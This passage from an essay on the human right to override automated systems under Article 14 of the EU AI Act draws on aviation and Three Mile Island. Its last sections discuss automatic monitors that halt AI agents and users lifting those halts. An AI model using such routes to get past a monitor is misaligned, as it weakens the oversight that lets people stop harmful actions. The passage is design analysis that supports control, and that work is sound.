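and after a third override it is 91%. On these figures, the system should stay off after the second or third override until somebody switches it back on. The Lion Air captain countered the automatic trim 21 times.

The weak point is the assumption that the operator makes a new judgement each time. At Three Mile Island the crew kept the flow low because of a single mistaken belief, so their tenth minute of restricting it was no better evidence that they were right than their first. A second person who had not yet formed a view could judge the situation independently. Herrmann recommends a similar check over a longer period, in which people who keep interrupting a system for the same reason discuss why with other users and experts, and change its settings permanently if necessary.

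He also suggests that a system might end an operator's intervention early if it could lead to danger. That would leave the final decision to the system, which is hard to reconcile with a right to override it in any particular situation. Article 14's wording on proportionality could justify this, but the supplier would need good evidence that the system recognises danger better than the person who has just interrupted it.

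### When a monitor halts an AI agent

Companies that develop and use AI agents also face the reverse problem, when an automatic monitor halts an agent that a person wants to keep running. The person is then the operator, and the monitor is the system that takes control. At Google, for example, an engineer can lift a halt by approving an AI Operator action that the control system has held back as risky.

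Letting the user lift a halt reduces the disruption from nuisance activations. It also leaves the decision with someone who wants the task finished and may share the agent's mistaken view of it. Approval from a colleague outside the task would be slower, as approval of an agent's fixes often is, but it would add an independent judgement, which a user's repeated insistence does not. The delay matters less here than in a cockpit, because an agent that has stopped usually does no further harm. However, halting an agent halfway through a repair may leave a service in a worse condition than finishing the repair or never starting it. A monitor must therefore bring the work to a halt in a safe state, as Article 14 requires of a stop button.

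Needless halts would annoy even staff who accept that a monitor should be able to stop their work, so complaints alone would not show that staff resent losing authority. A company would learn more from how often users lift a halt and how often the halted action would have done harm. If users lifted halts on harmless actions and left the others in place, their power to override would be improving the result. If they lifted both kinds at the same rate, the company would have good reason to give the decision to someone else.
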